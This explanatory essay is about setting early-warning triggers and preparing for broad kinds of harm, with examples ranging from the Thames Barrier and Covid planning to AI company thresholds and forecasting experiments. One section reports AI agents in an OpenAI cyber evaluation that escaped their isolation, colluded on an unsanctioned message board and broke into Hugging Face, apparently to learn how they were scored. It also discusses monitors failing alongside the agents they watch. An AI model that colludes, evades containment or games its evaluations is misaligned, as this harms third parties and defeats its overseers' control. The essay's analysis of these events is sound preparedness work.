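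In *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, Brand and Haigh describe how the agency and the University of Southampton then simulated future closures many times, varying the tides, storm surges and forecast accuracy. The results brought the deadline for raising the upstream walls forward by 15 years, partly because of new climate data and partly because tides follow cycles lasting several years, so closures bunch together in some years. The table gives the dates before and after the update, from the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

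| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide what will follow the present barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

For the period after 2070, the agency had favoured either upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one further downstream. When it recalculated the costs and benefits, the differences between all the options had narrowed, so it began considering them all again. To keep them possible, it plans to work out by 2030 how to secure the land each would need. That costs little compared with a barrier and would be hard to do later if housing already covered the site.

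The 2023 dates may already be too late. The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in August that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. A new one would cost at least £20 billion and could take 30 years to build. If it takes 30 years, work must start by 2030 to finish by 2060, and should have started by 2020 to finish by 2050, but the agency is not due to choose an option until 2040. The officials also expect closures to reach 50 a year by 2035, which is 15 years before the higher upstream walls are due.

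The agency can gain some time. It hopes better tide forecasts will mean fewer precautionary closures, and from 2035 it intends to stop using the barrier against smaller river floods. Thirty years may also be a pessimistic estimate, although the present barrier opened 31 years after the 1953 flood that prompted it. Still, even this carefully monitored plan for a slow change may have a decision point that is ten or more years too late, because building takes so long.

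### How early the warning must come

A trigger is useful only if it leaves planners enough time to decide on, build and start the response before conditions reach the limit. For something that rises steadily, like the sea, the highest useful trigger is the limit minus the rise expected in that time. If the limit is 50 cm, the sea rises 1 cm a year and the response takes 30 years, the trigger can be no higher than 20 cm.

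A quantity that doubles at regular intervals needs a different rule. If the response takes R months and the quantity doubles every d months, it will double R/d times while people are responding. Therefore:

highest safe trigger = dangerous level × 2^(−R/d)

If a response takes 12 months and the quantity being tracked doubles every three, it will double four times before the response is complete, so the trigger can be no higher than one sixteenth of the dangerous level. If the quantity doubles every seven months, it will double about 1.7 times, and the trigger can be as high as 30 per cent of the dangerous level. The table also gives the highest safe trigger, as a share of the dangerous level, for shorter response times.

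| Time needed to respond | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6% | 30% |
| 6 months | 25% | 55% |
| 3 months | 50% | 74% |

Suppose a government decides that AI systems become dangerous in some respect once they can finish software tasks that take a person 160 hours. It needs a year to respond and assumes that the length of task the systems can finish doubles every seven months, so it sets the trigger at 49 hours. If the true doubling time is three months, the systems will reach 160 hours about five months after the trigger, and the response will be seven months late. If the government instead assumes three months and the true doubling time is seven, it will set the trigger at 10 hours and have the response ready 16 months early. That wastes money, perhaps a lot, but leaves no one unprotected.

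Slow measurement also reduces the time available to act. If testers measure once every three months and take a month to publish, the government may not learn for four months that a level has been reached, so it in effect needs 16 months instead of 12. With a three-month doubling time, the trigger then has to drop from a sixteenth of the dangerous level to about a fortieth, or four hours. The Environment Agency planned its latest five-yearly check of the Thames for 2025 and published a summary in August 2026. That pace is acceptable for tracking the sea but far too slow for anything that doubles every few months. Sarma and colleagues say annual assessments would be too slow for AI if transformative systems arrive in the late 2020s, and suggest tracking several indicators in near real time.

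Under the formula, a government has to act while the measure still looks harmless. A minister who wants to spend money at a sixteenth of the dangerous level will face colleagues who correctly object that nothing has happened. Triggers this low also produce more false alarms. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage the system's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed warnings let harm build up. Responding faster is usually better than setting the trigger so low. If a government cuts its response time from 12 months to six, it can raise the trigger from 6 to 25 per cent of the dangerous level.

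### Capability thresholds at AI companies

The leading AI developers have written plans of this kind for their own models. In early 2026 Mengesha compared Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" categories of risk, and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. Each system sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon. The company tests its models for warning signs, and a named group decides whether a model has reached a threshold. If it has, the company is supposed to apply stricter safeguards.

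These thresholds mostly describe the dangerous ability itself, not a point well before it. A trigger that late would leave too little time to build a flood wall, but a company can hold a model back until the safeguards are ready, while the Environment Agency can't delay the tide. So a late trigger can be safe if the company is willing to wait. Being able to wait helps less with dangers that begin before release, such as theft of the model or harm from the company's own use of it, and it doesn't help if a rival releases a similar model without safeguards.

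California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks, including how they set thresholds, and to follow them. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from January 2027. Neither law sets the thresholds. A developer can change its own, but the Californian law requires it to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

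Sarma and colleagues propose triggers for governments instead of companies. One is AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and another is AI automating more than half of AI research. They argue that if either happened, officials would have to revise plans that assume advanced AI is a long way off. They also want each policy to follow the evidence most relevant to it, so security measures would respond to what AI systems can do, while help for workers could wait for changes in the labour market. Waiting makes sense if retraining schemes can expand quickly, but if they take three years to set up, the labour-market figures might come too late.

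Whether the software trigger leaves enough time depends on what officials fear. Two weeks of full-time work is about 80 hours. At the fast rate, going from there to a one-month project takes one doubling, or three months. Going to a one-year project, about 2,000 hours, takes 4.6 doublings, or 14 months.

### How triggers fail

The measure may stop working before it reaches the trigger. METR's old set of software tasks gives unreliable results above 16 hours, so it could not have shown that a system had reached 80 hours. The problem with the research trigger is that nobody has agreed how to count. If AI writes nearly all of a company's code while people choose the experiments, the company could defend putting AI's share of the research at 90 per cent or at 30. Sarma and colleagues think developers are best placed to measure this, but that they may be reluctant to share the result because of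 competitors and regulators. They suggest common reporting standards, perhaps with government help.

A signpost can also miss the change because it tracks the wrong thing. Mengesha mentions several possible harms for which the companies' frameworks have no explicit trigger, including criminals running AI agents in large numbers and psychological damage to vulnerable people who talk to a chatbot for a long time. The psychological damage depends on how many people use a model and for how long, so it could become serious without any model gaining a new ability, and even a better test of biological knowledge would not detect it.

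*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* recommends that public bodies set triggers based on patterns of incidents and misuse as well as on what an AI system can do. Meeting a trigger would automatically lead to stricter access, independent review or suspension. Incident reports can reveal a form of harm that nobody had thought to test for. But they arrive after somebody has been harmed, so they work best for damage that starts small.

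Even when a trigger works, people may change it as they get near it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards of its third safety level, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical knowledge make, for example, biological weapons. About a week earlier it had narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by the most sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it replaced its whole safety policy and dropped a promise to hold back more capable models until adequate safeguards were ready. It argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers paused and others carried on.

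Mengesha also describes a clause that lets Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them, and OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar one. These triggers relax the plan. They have some justification, since holding back one of two equally dangerous models may protect nobody. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful developer can set the standard for all of them.

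An organisation that never changed its triggers would be ignoring what it had learned, so revising one is not in itself a failure. The Environment Agency revised its dates 27 years before the new deadline for the upstream walls, kept the heights the same, and committed itself and its partners to spending money sooner. Anthropic changed its security standard days before it had to meet it, and the change made the standard easier to meet, though it may be true that no company can yet stop a determined expert on its own staff. Outsiders can see the timing and direction of a change, though not the motive, and the Californian rule on publishing changes should make this easier. Mengesha suggests a stronger remedy, in which companies put up money and lose it if they don't act when a trigger they have declared is reached.

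The last problem is that the response may not be ready. A government could agree to suspend a dangerous AI service at a certain trigger, then find when the trigger is reached that it has no legal power to do so, or that hospitals rely on the service. The Thames plan has a milder version of this problem. In 2012 the agency allowed five years for planning the downstream upgrades, and in 2023 it raised this to between 10 and 15 years.

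### Does a flawed trigger still force preparation?

Supporters of triggers can accept all this and reply that even a badly placed one makes an organisation prepare. The timing formula gives them a good argument, because it shows that preparation makes up for a great deal of error in the trigger. Suppose that eight of the 12 months needed for a response are work that people could do beforehand, such as designing safeguards, hiring staff and getting legal powers. With that done, the response takes four months, and at a three-month doubling time the trigger could be at 40 per cent of the dangerous level. If the organisation keeps the trigger at a sixteenth of that level, the response will still be in time even if the measure reads six times too low.

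But the benefit comes from doing the work early, and a trigger does not guarantee that anyone will. Eleven years after the agency set the 2040 deadline for the Thames, the deadline had not led to much preparation. The agency's partners were still asking it to set out the steps for raising the defences, and the plan for doing so is now due by 2030. But the scheduled review revealed the problem with 17 years left, and an agency without a plan might have found out much later.

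Anthropic's experience in May 2025 is better evidence for the reply. The company could not tell whether its model had reached the threshold, which is a serious flaw in a trigger, but the safeguards were ready and it applied them. It had a strong reason to have them ready, because its own rules would not have let it release the model without them. That reason is weaker now that it has dropped the promise to wait.

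The reply is less convincing when several parties have to share the cost. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which players pay into a common fund to avoid a shared disaster. When players don't know where the threshold for the disaster is, or how bad it will be, contributions collapse because each player expects the others to hold back, even though they all understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. A vague trigger shared by several AI companies could have the same effect, whereas a company with its own vague trigger doesn't have to convince anyone else.

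What a trigger commits people to do also matters. A trigger that requires a safeguard creates work as soon as the organisation takes it seriously, because someone has to build the safeguard. The two triggers from Sarma and colleagues mainly require officials to revise their assumptions, which they can put off until the trigger is met without breaking any rule. These triggers would force more preparation if each department had to write its alternative plan now and say how many months it would take to carry out. The department also needs that figure to decide where to set the trigger.

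## Preparing for kinds of harm rather than particular events

A trigger can miss a harm that nobody thought of, because somebody has to choose what it measures. Planners can partly avoid this problem by listing what they would have to do in an emergency instead of guessing which emergency it will be. Whether the cause is a virus, a cyberattack or a wave of lay-offs, a government has to notice the event, find extra people and supplies, repair the damage and have the legal power to act. Planners can work out which of these capabilities many different events would require, and build those first.

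| Function | New virus | Attack on hospital computers | Sudden mass lay-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Laboratories that can identify an unfamiliar infection | Staff who watch networks for unusual activity | Weekly payroll figures |
| Surge capacity | Spare beds and trained reserve staff | Engineers on call and paper procedures | Caseworkers who can handle many more claims |
| Repair | A plan for clearing postponed operations | Clean backups | Retraining and help with finding work |
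| Authority to act | Power to close premises | Power to disconnect a supplier | Power to extend payments without a new law |

Each row of the table has one name but covers resources that cannot replace one another, such as nurses, data backups and help with rent, so a department cannot buy "surge capacity" in general. Planners need functions that are specific enough for someone to buy, staff or rehearse, but general enough to help in more than one column. Emergency money, clear legal powers and officials who already know one another probably come closest.

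### From one worst enemy to many missions

Armed forces have long worked on this problem, because they buy equipment that lasts for decades and rarely know whom they will fight. For nearly 40 years after Robert McNamara became US defense secretary in 1961, American planners sized their forces mainly against a "bounding threat", an enemy so demanding that forces able to handle it could presumably handle any other. *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, a 2002 RAND monograph by Paul Davis, calls this a trick. The trick worked because the Soviet Union was a threat on land, at sea, in the air and in space at once. In the 1990s planners replaced the Soviet threat with simultaneous wars against Iraq and North Korea. These were meant as illustrations, but planners came to treat them as the wars they would actually have to fight.

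Davis's alternative is capabilities-based planning, which means building abilities that suit a wide range of challenges within a limited budget. Planners begin by listing many possible conflicts by name only. Davis's list has 15, from a North Korean invasion of the South to attacks on drug lords. The planners then look for missions that recur across the list, such as quickly halting an invading army or destroying mobile missiles. For each mission they design several options, test them in widely varying circumstances, and choose among them by cost.

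Davis's main example is stopping an invading army within about 100 km, using only aircraft and missiles. The analysts varied the army's speed, the number of vehicles they had to destroy to stop it, how long its air defences held out, and how many aircraft were in place on the first day. The forces met the goal only when several of these were favourable at once. Against a slow army that gave up after losing 1,000 vehicles, for instance, they needed to get past the air defences within a day and have the equivalent of at least 100 fighter aircraft already there. Buying more aircraft is therefore of little use if they arrive late.

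The budget matters as much as the missions, since no country can prepare for everything. In an example with invented figures, Davis scores spending options from 0 to 10 on their value for two kinds of war, for managing forces, and for deterring enemies. A $50 million package of small bombs scores 6.2 and a $1 billion communications package scores 6.4. Because the bombs score almost as high for far less money, they are the obvious first purchase even if the weights given to each purpose are somewhat wrong.

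Capabilities-based planning still involves thinking about particular enemies. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) faults the older method more for relying on single scenarios than for using threats. Davis also thinks planners need concrete scenarios, partly because people have better ideas when the problem seems real. For example, a helicopter designer who has thought about deserts as well as mountains is more likely to protect the rotor blades from dust.

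### Preparing to be unprepared

In *Driving in the Dark* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argues that long-range predictions about security will usually fail however much planners improve them, so planners should "prepare to be unprepared". In 1990, American defence planners did not foresee the break-up of the Soviet Union or the long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

Danzig gives the example of armoured vehicles, which the United States designed to fight the Soviet Union and then sent to Iraq, where roadside bombs caused 50 to 80 per cent of American deaths between mid-2005 and early 2008. All the main types of bomb had appeared by 2005, but the Pentagon took more than two years to act on requests for mine-resistant vehicles. Some officers objected that these tipped over too easily and would be useful only in a kind of war they hoped would soon end. An official who defended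 the delay argued that nobody could have foreseen the need in 2003. Danzig agrees, and concludes that the Pentagon needs a faster way of deciding.

Danzig recommends making decisions quickly but leaving some details, such as the choice of software, until late in a project. Factories should be able to switch products, and equipment should be adaptable. The military should also build some things to last only a few years, and keep competing designs in service even when that means duplication. Each of these measures has a drawback. For example, a factory that can make many things usually can't make any one of them as cheaply as a specialized factory can.

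Danzig has better evidence that prediction is hard than he has for his proposed remedies. On the difficulty of prediction, he can cite Tetlock's study of 284 experts and more than 27,000 forecasts. His case for adaptable factories and faster decisions rests more on individual military programmes and comparisons with private firms.

### The pandemic Britain planned for

Pandemic planning can be judged more fully in hindsight, because Britain had a plan before Covid-19 and a public inquiry with legal powers to obtain documents compared it with what happened. In *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024) concludes that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", although in 2019 many people thought it was among the best-prepared countries in the world.

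British officials had a worst-case scenario for each main type of outbreak. In 2019, the worst case for influenza was nearly 33 million people ill and 820,000 deaths. For a new infectious disease it was 2,000 people ill and 200 deaths, because officials had based it on SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. By June 2023, Covid-19 had contributed to more than 225,000 deaths in the UK. Officials had therefore recognised that a pandemic could kill hundreds of thousands of people, but they had linked a death toll of that size to influenza rather than to a new disease.

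The mistake mattered because the two scenarios called for different responses. The influenza planners assumed that the virus would spread whatever anyone did. Their strategy, published in 2011, aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. The new-disease scenario assumed that basic contact tracing (finding and warning the people an infected person has met) would stop the outbreak while it was small. Nobody had planned to trace contacts on the scale of a pandemic. Covid-19 was as widespread as the influenza scenario but called for the methods of the new-disease scenario, so neither plan suited it. Hallett found that officials virtually abandoned the 2011 strategy as soon as they had to use it.

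Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit, told the Inquiry that nobody could plan for everything. Her unit had used risk assessments to identify the capabilities the country needed, and relied on adapting those capabilities quickly. It lacked the staff to work through many pandemic scenarios.

This is close to what Davis recommends, so the British failure was partly a failure of capabilities-based planning as officials practised it. They had based their list of capabilities largely on one bounding threat, influenza, which they assumed would represent all pandemics. They may also have listed some capabilities that did not exist. Risk assessments from 2008 to 2019 repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS, but the government could not produce one, and Hallett was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

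Prevention was also largely missing from the list. In October 2013 Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister that departments were using the national risk assessment well to handle emergencies but only patchily to prevent them. He raised this twice more in 2014 and told the Inquiry he was "beginning to sound like a broken record".

Hallett knew which disease had arrived, so the judgement could owe something to hindsight. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the Inquiry that influenza had been the biggest predictable threat, and Hallett agrees that it was reasonable to give it priority. Several government bodies described Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event that nobody could have foreseen. Hallett rejects this because two dangerous coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had appeared within ten years of each other. That argument is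 convincing, and it relies only on what officials knew in 2019. Planners could have foreseen a coronavirus that spread more easily than SARS, even though nobody could have predicted Covid-19 itself.

Hallett makes ten recommendations, including that governments assess a range of scenarios for each kind of risk, hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, and pay outsiders to challenge official advice. She also wants more "hibernated" studies, which researchers design in advance and can quickly adapt to a new outbreak. Officials should also take the country's capabilities into account when they assess risk. A country that can test and trace at scale faces a smaller risk from the same virus, so its assessment should show a lower figure.

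General preparation also includes the population's health and spare hospital capacity, which emergency planners don't control. A hospital with no spare beds in normal times has no surge capacity, whatever its emergency plan. Britain entered 2020 with high rates of heart disease, diabetes and obesity, and with health services already close to full.

### Families of virus

Vaccine researchers can prepare for whole families of viruses instead of individual diseases. Hallett cites an estimate that mammals and birds carry more than 1.5 million undescribed viruses, about half of which might be able to infect people. Nobody could prepare a vaccine against each one. But the viruses already known to infect people belong to only about two dozen families, and members of a family tend to have similar structures.

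In the prototype pathogen approach, which Barney Graham and Nancy Sullivan of the US National Institutes of Health set out in 2018, researchers choose one or more representative viruses from each virus family. They work out which part of the virus a vaccine should show to the immune system, how to keep that part in the right shape, and which kind of vaccine works best. They test the resulting vaccine in animals and, ideally, in small human trials. When a relative of the prototype starts infecting people, researchers can reuse most of the design.

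Covid-19 was the first big test of preparing for a kind of virus rather than a particular one. Researchers working on MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus, had learned to lock the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, in the shape it has before entry. Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus around 10 January 2020. The National Institutes of Health and Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March.

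The vaccine researchers had not predicted Covid-19 any better than the British planners. Both groups had studied earlier coronaviruses, but the planners prepared for another small outbreak like SARS, while the researchers prepared for features that related coronaviruses might share. The researchers had to be right about the virus's structure, but not about when it would emerge, where it would come from or how many people it would infect.

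This is only one success, and coronaviruses may have been an easy family to vaccinate against. By 2020, researchers had worked on HIV for more than 35 years without producing an effective vaccine, so knowing a virus well does not guarantee a vaccine design that can be reused. Even the fast Covid-19 vaccines did not reach the public until December 2020, and for most of that year countries depended on testing, tracing, spare hospital beds and lockdowns.

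Some preparation is even more general. Danzig describes a US military research programme that showed it could make a million doses of vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks. The method works for many different proteins, so nobody has to predict the virus. But somebody still has to know which protein to make, and they learn that from the prototype work.

### What the AI games found missing

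People planning for AI have begun using crisis games to look for missing functions. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) brings together 26 tabletop games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026. People from government, business and civil society played decision-makers after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do.

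The report's main conclusion is that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. In nearly every game, players warned that whole categories of workers could lose their jobs fast enough to overwhelm existing safety nets. They also asked for playbooks that officials would agree on in advance, for a period when the economy, public trust and control of the technology might all be failing together.

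A safety net that can grow quickly is a good example of a general function. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two million people lose their jobs evenly over 13 weeks, and the benefits office can process 50,000 claims a week. At the end, 1.35 million people are still waiting, and the office needs another 27 weeks to clear the backlog. If it can triple its pace after four weeks, 450,000 are waiting at the end, and it needs only three more weeks. The office can prepare for this without knowing whether accountants or lorry drivers will lose their jobs, but people planning retraining need to know, so they can prepare much less in advance.

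The games are weak evidence about what will happen, because the organisers wrote the crises, and players who are told that AGI has upended the economy will naturally conclude that the government is unprepared. So far, AI has had no large effect on overall employment. The games are better evidence about gaps in existing plans, which can be real even when the crisis is invented. For example, a player may ask who has the power to extend payments and find that nobody at the table knows.

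RAND has run the same kind of exercise on other crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten games in which 119 participants dealt with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. A planner following Davis could compare the two series and start with whatever was missing in both.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI incident tested people's preparations. OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

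People had named nearly all the elements beforehand. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework treated cyberattack ability as one of the main dangers to track. *AI 2027* included a model that could break into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. Researchers had also documented many cases of models gaming their tests.

The combination was less familiar. Safety frameworks dealt mostly with criminals who misuse a model, and in stories about AI escaping control, the AI usually had some larger ambition. These agents were apparently trying to learn more about how they would be graded. The harm also came from the kind of test that companies use to check whether a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold, and it fell on a company that was not running the test. A planner who had prepared only for a criminal with a chatbot, or only for an AI trying to take over the world, would have been unprepared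 for this.

Preparing by function required less foresight than predicting the particular event. Hugging Face needed to be able to notice an intruder, cut off its access, check what it had changed and warn other companies, whatever the intruder's motive. OpenAI needed to be able to see what its agents were saying to one another and stop them all at once. Investigators needed good records. All of these would also help against ordinary criminals. However, it is easy to pick the right functions after the event.

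This kind of preparation is also harder when there are many agents. A security team that can deal with five intruders may be overwhelmed by 700. Kolt and colleagues argue that human oversight may not work at such a scale and that automated oversight may become necessary despite its risks. They also warn that systems built on the same AI model can share its faults. If a company used one model both to run its agents and to monitor them, the agents and the monitor might fail together.

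Rehearsals had also concentrated on a different level of response. Nine months earlier, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) had described four games in which players acted as the US president's senior security advisers, but in July the staff of two companies had to make the first decisions.

California sued OpenAI in November, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). The court may face a question like Hallett's, because few people could have foreseen 700 agents attacking Hugging Face to learn about their marks, but many had foreseen that agents trained to hack might escape from a test.

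### Resilience or prevention

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend basing AI policy on resilience, by which they mean acting now to improve society's ability to deal with unexpected developments. They propose reporting systems for AI accidents, protection for whistleblowers, more technical experts in government and help for defenders, such as software developers, in using AI. They think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe rest on too little evidence to justify drastic measures. They argue that one such measure, restricting powerful AI to a few companies, would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

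The opposing view is that some outcomes can't be repaired. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, starts from the prediction that a race to build AI smarter than humans would end in extinction or in a small group gaining permanent control of the world. Resilience would be little use against either, so the paper proposes a specific plan. In this plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid the race, and they delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and each country could destroy the other's AI computing power if the deal collapsed.

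Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may change society as much as electricity did. They separate measures that would help no matter what AI becomes from measures that would help if it is a normal technology. Encouraging companies to release open models is in the second group. Someone who expects superintelligence could accept the first group and reject the second. A society with many open models might be more resilient to ordinary failures but less able to stop a catastrophic one.

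In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the AI Futures Project's plan the least bad one they know of. The project concedes that the plan is a recommendation, not a prediction of what governments will do, and compares working out its effects to predicting how best to fight a third world war. One reader replied that it leaves out a politically likely alternative, in which the American government takes over the AI companies. The objection matters because preventing a particular event requires foresight about politics as well as technology, and a treaty designed for one form of the AI race may not fit another.

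Both sides want outsiders to know much more about what AI companies are doing, and neither wants a handful of companies to control the technology. They disagree mainly about whether small, repairable failures will come before the worst ones, and whether people will still be in control when they try to learn from them. The Hugging Face break-in gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because people survived it, investigated it and could learn from it, and OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot". But one recoverable failure does not show that the next will be recoverable, and the agents had already got round the isolation meant to contain them.

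The choice is less stark if prevention can also be a general function. Contact tracing prevents infections even if nobody predicted the virus, and Britain's plan was weak partly because officials had prepared to cope with deaths rather than prevent them. For AI, the nearest equivalent may be the ability to find large training runs and groups of agents and stop them quickly. This would help against a stolen model, a faulty one or one with hidden goals, and it requires much less foresight than a treaty with a timetable. It would not settle the dispute, though, because whoever could stop any AI system would hold the kind of concentrated power that both sides fear.

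## The methods compared and combined

A ministry deciding which emergency functions to pay for could consult forecasters, write scenarios or simulate its plans on a computer. Researchers have seldom tried two of these methods on the same problem, so officials have little evidence about which method to choose.

### Training in probability and training in scenarios

In 2011 a research agency of the US intelligence services began a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that one group, the Good Judgment Project, ran as part of the tournament. It randomly assigned each forecaster to 45 minutes of training in probability, 45 minutes of training in scenarios, or no training. The probability training taught people to look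 up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The scenario training taught them to imagine more possible futures, draw decision trees and make sure the probabilities of rival outcomes did not add up to more than 100 per cent.

The researchers also varied how people worked. Some forecast alone, some forecast alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams of up to 25. In the first year, about 1,600 people took part and 85 questions closed, including whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose office in Italy before 2012.

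The table gives average Brier scores for forecasts made in a question's first week and in its last. The researchers used Brier's original formula, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no". Its scores run from 0 (perfect) to 2 and, on yes-or-no questions, are twice those of the version used earlier.

| How people worked | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
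| Alone | 0.44, then 0.31 | 0.41, then 0.29 | 0.40, then 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.42, then 0.30 | 0.39, then 0.28 | 0.36, then 0.23 |
| In teams | 0.42, then 0.22 | 0.36, then 0.24 | 0.35, then 0.19 |

Both kinds of training helped, and probability training helped more, but the gains were small. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who always gave 53 per cent to the outcome that occurred would score 0.44, and one who always gave it 55 per cent would score 0.40. Working in a team made at least as much difference by the last week, when untrained teams scored 0.22 and trained people working alone scored 0.29.

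Probability training's lead over scenario training is also fragile. Among forecasters who had attempted more than 30 questions, the two groups did about equally well, scoring 10 and 11 per cent better than untrained people. The project merged the two modules in its second year, and the merged training improved scores by 12 per cent, about as much as either module had alone, although the questions were different.

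This trial can't show whether scenario planning is worse than forecasting, because the scenario module taught people to forecast. The score measured accuracy on questions the organisers had written, which stayed open for 102 days on average. Scenario planners mostly hope to learn about longer periods and questions that nobody has written.

Accuracy training cannot prevent poor scores when an unlikely event happens. In September 2011 the organisers asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20 per cent, in line with how often such things had happened, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people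 working alone. Starting from past frequencies was still the right policy, though it will sometimes produce poor scores.

RAND's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* compares the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates over several rounds, with crowdsourced forecasting. Both were used to predict when China will be able to make advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on computer chips. ThinkTankWeekly (2026), which summarises think-tank research, reports that both groups named similar influences and that the Delphi group was slightly more accurate. The forecasts were for 2026 and 2030, so only the 2026 forecasts can be checked yet, and a slight lead on one subject is little reason to prefer experts in general.

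### Forecasts and scenarios for the same fishery

Accurate forecasts do not guarantee good decisions, so *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) measured what people chose. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery to meet several goals under great uncertainty. Each explored the options with a computer tool that presented the future as either forecasts or scenarios.

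The Center for Research on Environmental Decisions' *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* describes a planned task in which participants would set catch limits, knowing that scientists disagreed about how many fish could be sustainably caught each year. One adaptive strategy would satisfy the conflicting goals across a wide range of scientific opinion, but the researchers planned to leave it off the starting list of strategies and make it hard to spot. They expected participants with scenarios to be more likely to find it.

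The two groups explored the options in much the same way, but people with scenarios chose robust strategies, which did well across the full range of uncertainty, significantly more often than people with forecasts. Gong and colleagues think this was largely because people with scenarios paid more attention to the worst futures. The scenarios therefore seem to have changed which options people were willing to pick more than which ones they looked at, a weaker effect than was hoped for in the plan.

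The researchers counted a robust choice as a good one, which is reasonable only if the forecasts are unreliable. Where scientists know the stock well, a cautious manager leaves fish in the sea that the fleet could safely have caught. One of the researchers, Lempert, helped invent robust decision making. But participants were randomly assigned, so the difference in their choices is believable, and the explanation fits the results of the transport workshops, where experts' views moved towards whichever scenario they had studied.

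*The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) uses several classic examples to show that fishery managers who choose the model with the best forecasting score can end up with worse results. Suppose, for example, that model A predicts next year's stock to within 5 per cent in ordinary years but has no point of collapse. Model B is usually 15 per cent out, but it includes a level below which the stock never recovers. Model A will score better every year until a manager who trusts it sets a quota that takes the stock below that level.

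*Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) describes workshops with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in southern California. The researchers showed managers the same long-term problem, an uncertain climate that could change both water supply and demand, in several formats. They wanted to learn which description of the uncertainty was most useful and to refine their approach. Workshops at one agency can show which formats confuse people, but without random assignment they can't show which one leads to better water planning.

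### Optimal, precautionary and robust plans for a lake

Researchers can compare decision rules without recruiting participants. *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) uses a simple computer model of a lake. People gain from activities that pollute the lake, but above some unknown level of pollution it may suddenly and perhaps irreversibly turn eutrophic, meaning nutrients feed so much algae that other life suffers.

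Lempert and Collins compared five approaches. One was to choose the plan with the best average result, and another was to follow the precautionary principle, which puts avoiding serious harm ahead of gains. The other three were versions of robust decision making: giving up some of the best possible performance to depend less on assumptions, looking for a plan that is good enough in a wide range of futures, and keeping options open. All three led to similar plans. Lempert and Collins concluded that robust plans may be better than optimal ones when uncertainty is deep enough and the list of options is rich enough.

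The condition about options is easy to overlook. In this invented example, the lake's tipping point is either low or high, and the numbers are each plan's value to the people around the lake.

| Plan | If the tipping point is low | If the tipping point is high |
|---|---|---|
| Pollute a little | 45 | 45 |
| Pollute a lot | −100 | 95 |
| Start low, monitor the lake, raise the limit if it is safe | 43 | 75 |

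If we first consider only the top two plans, polluting a lot has the better average when the chance of a low tipping point is below about 26 per cent. Someone who puts that chance at 15 per cent and someone who puts it at 40 per cent will therefore disagree about which plan is better on average. A strict precautionary rule would require polluting a little even if the chance were 1 per cent, although polluting a lot would then be worth about 93 on average.

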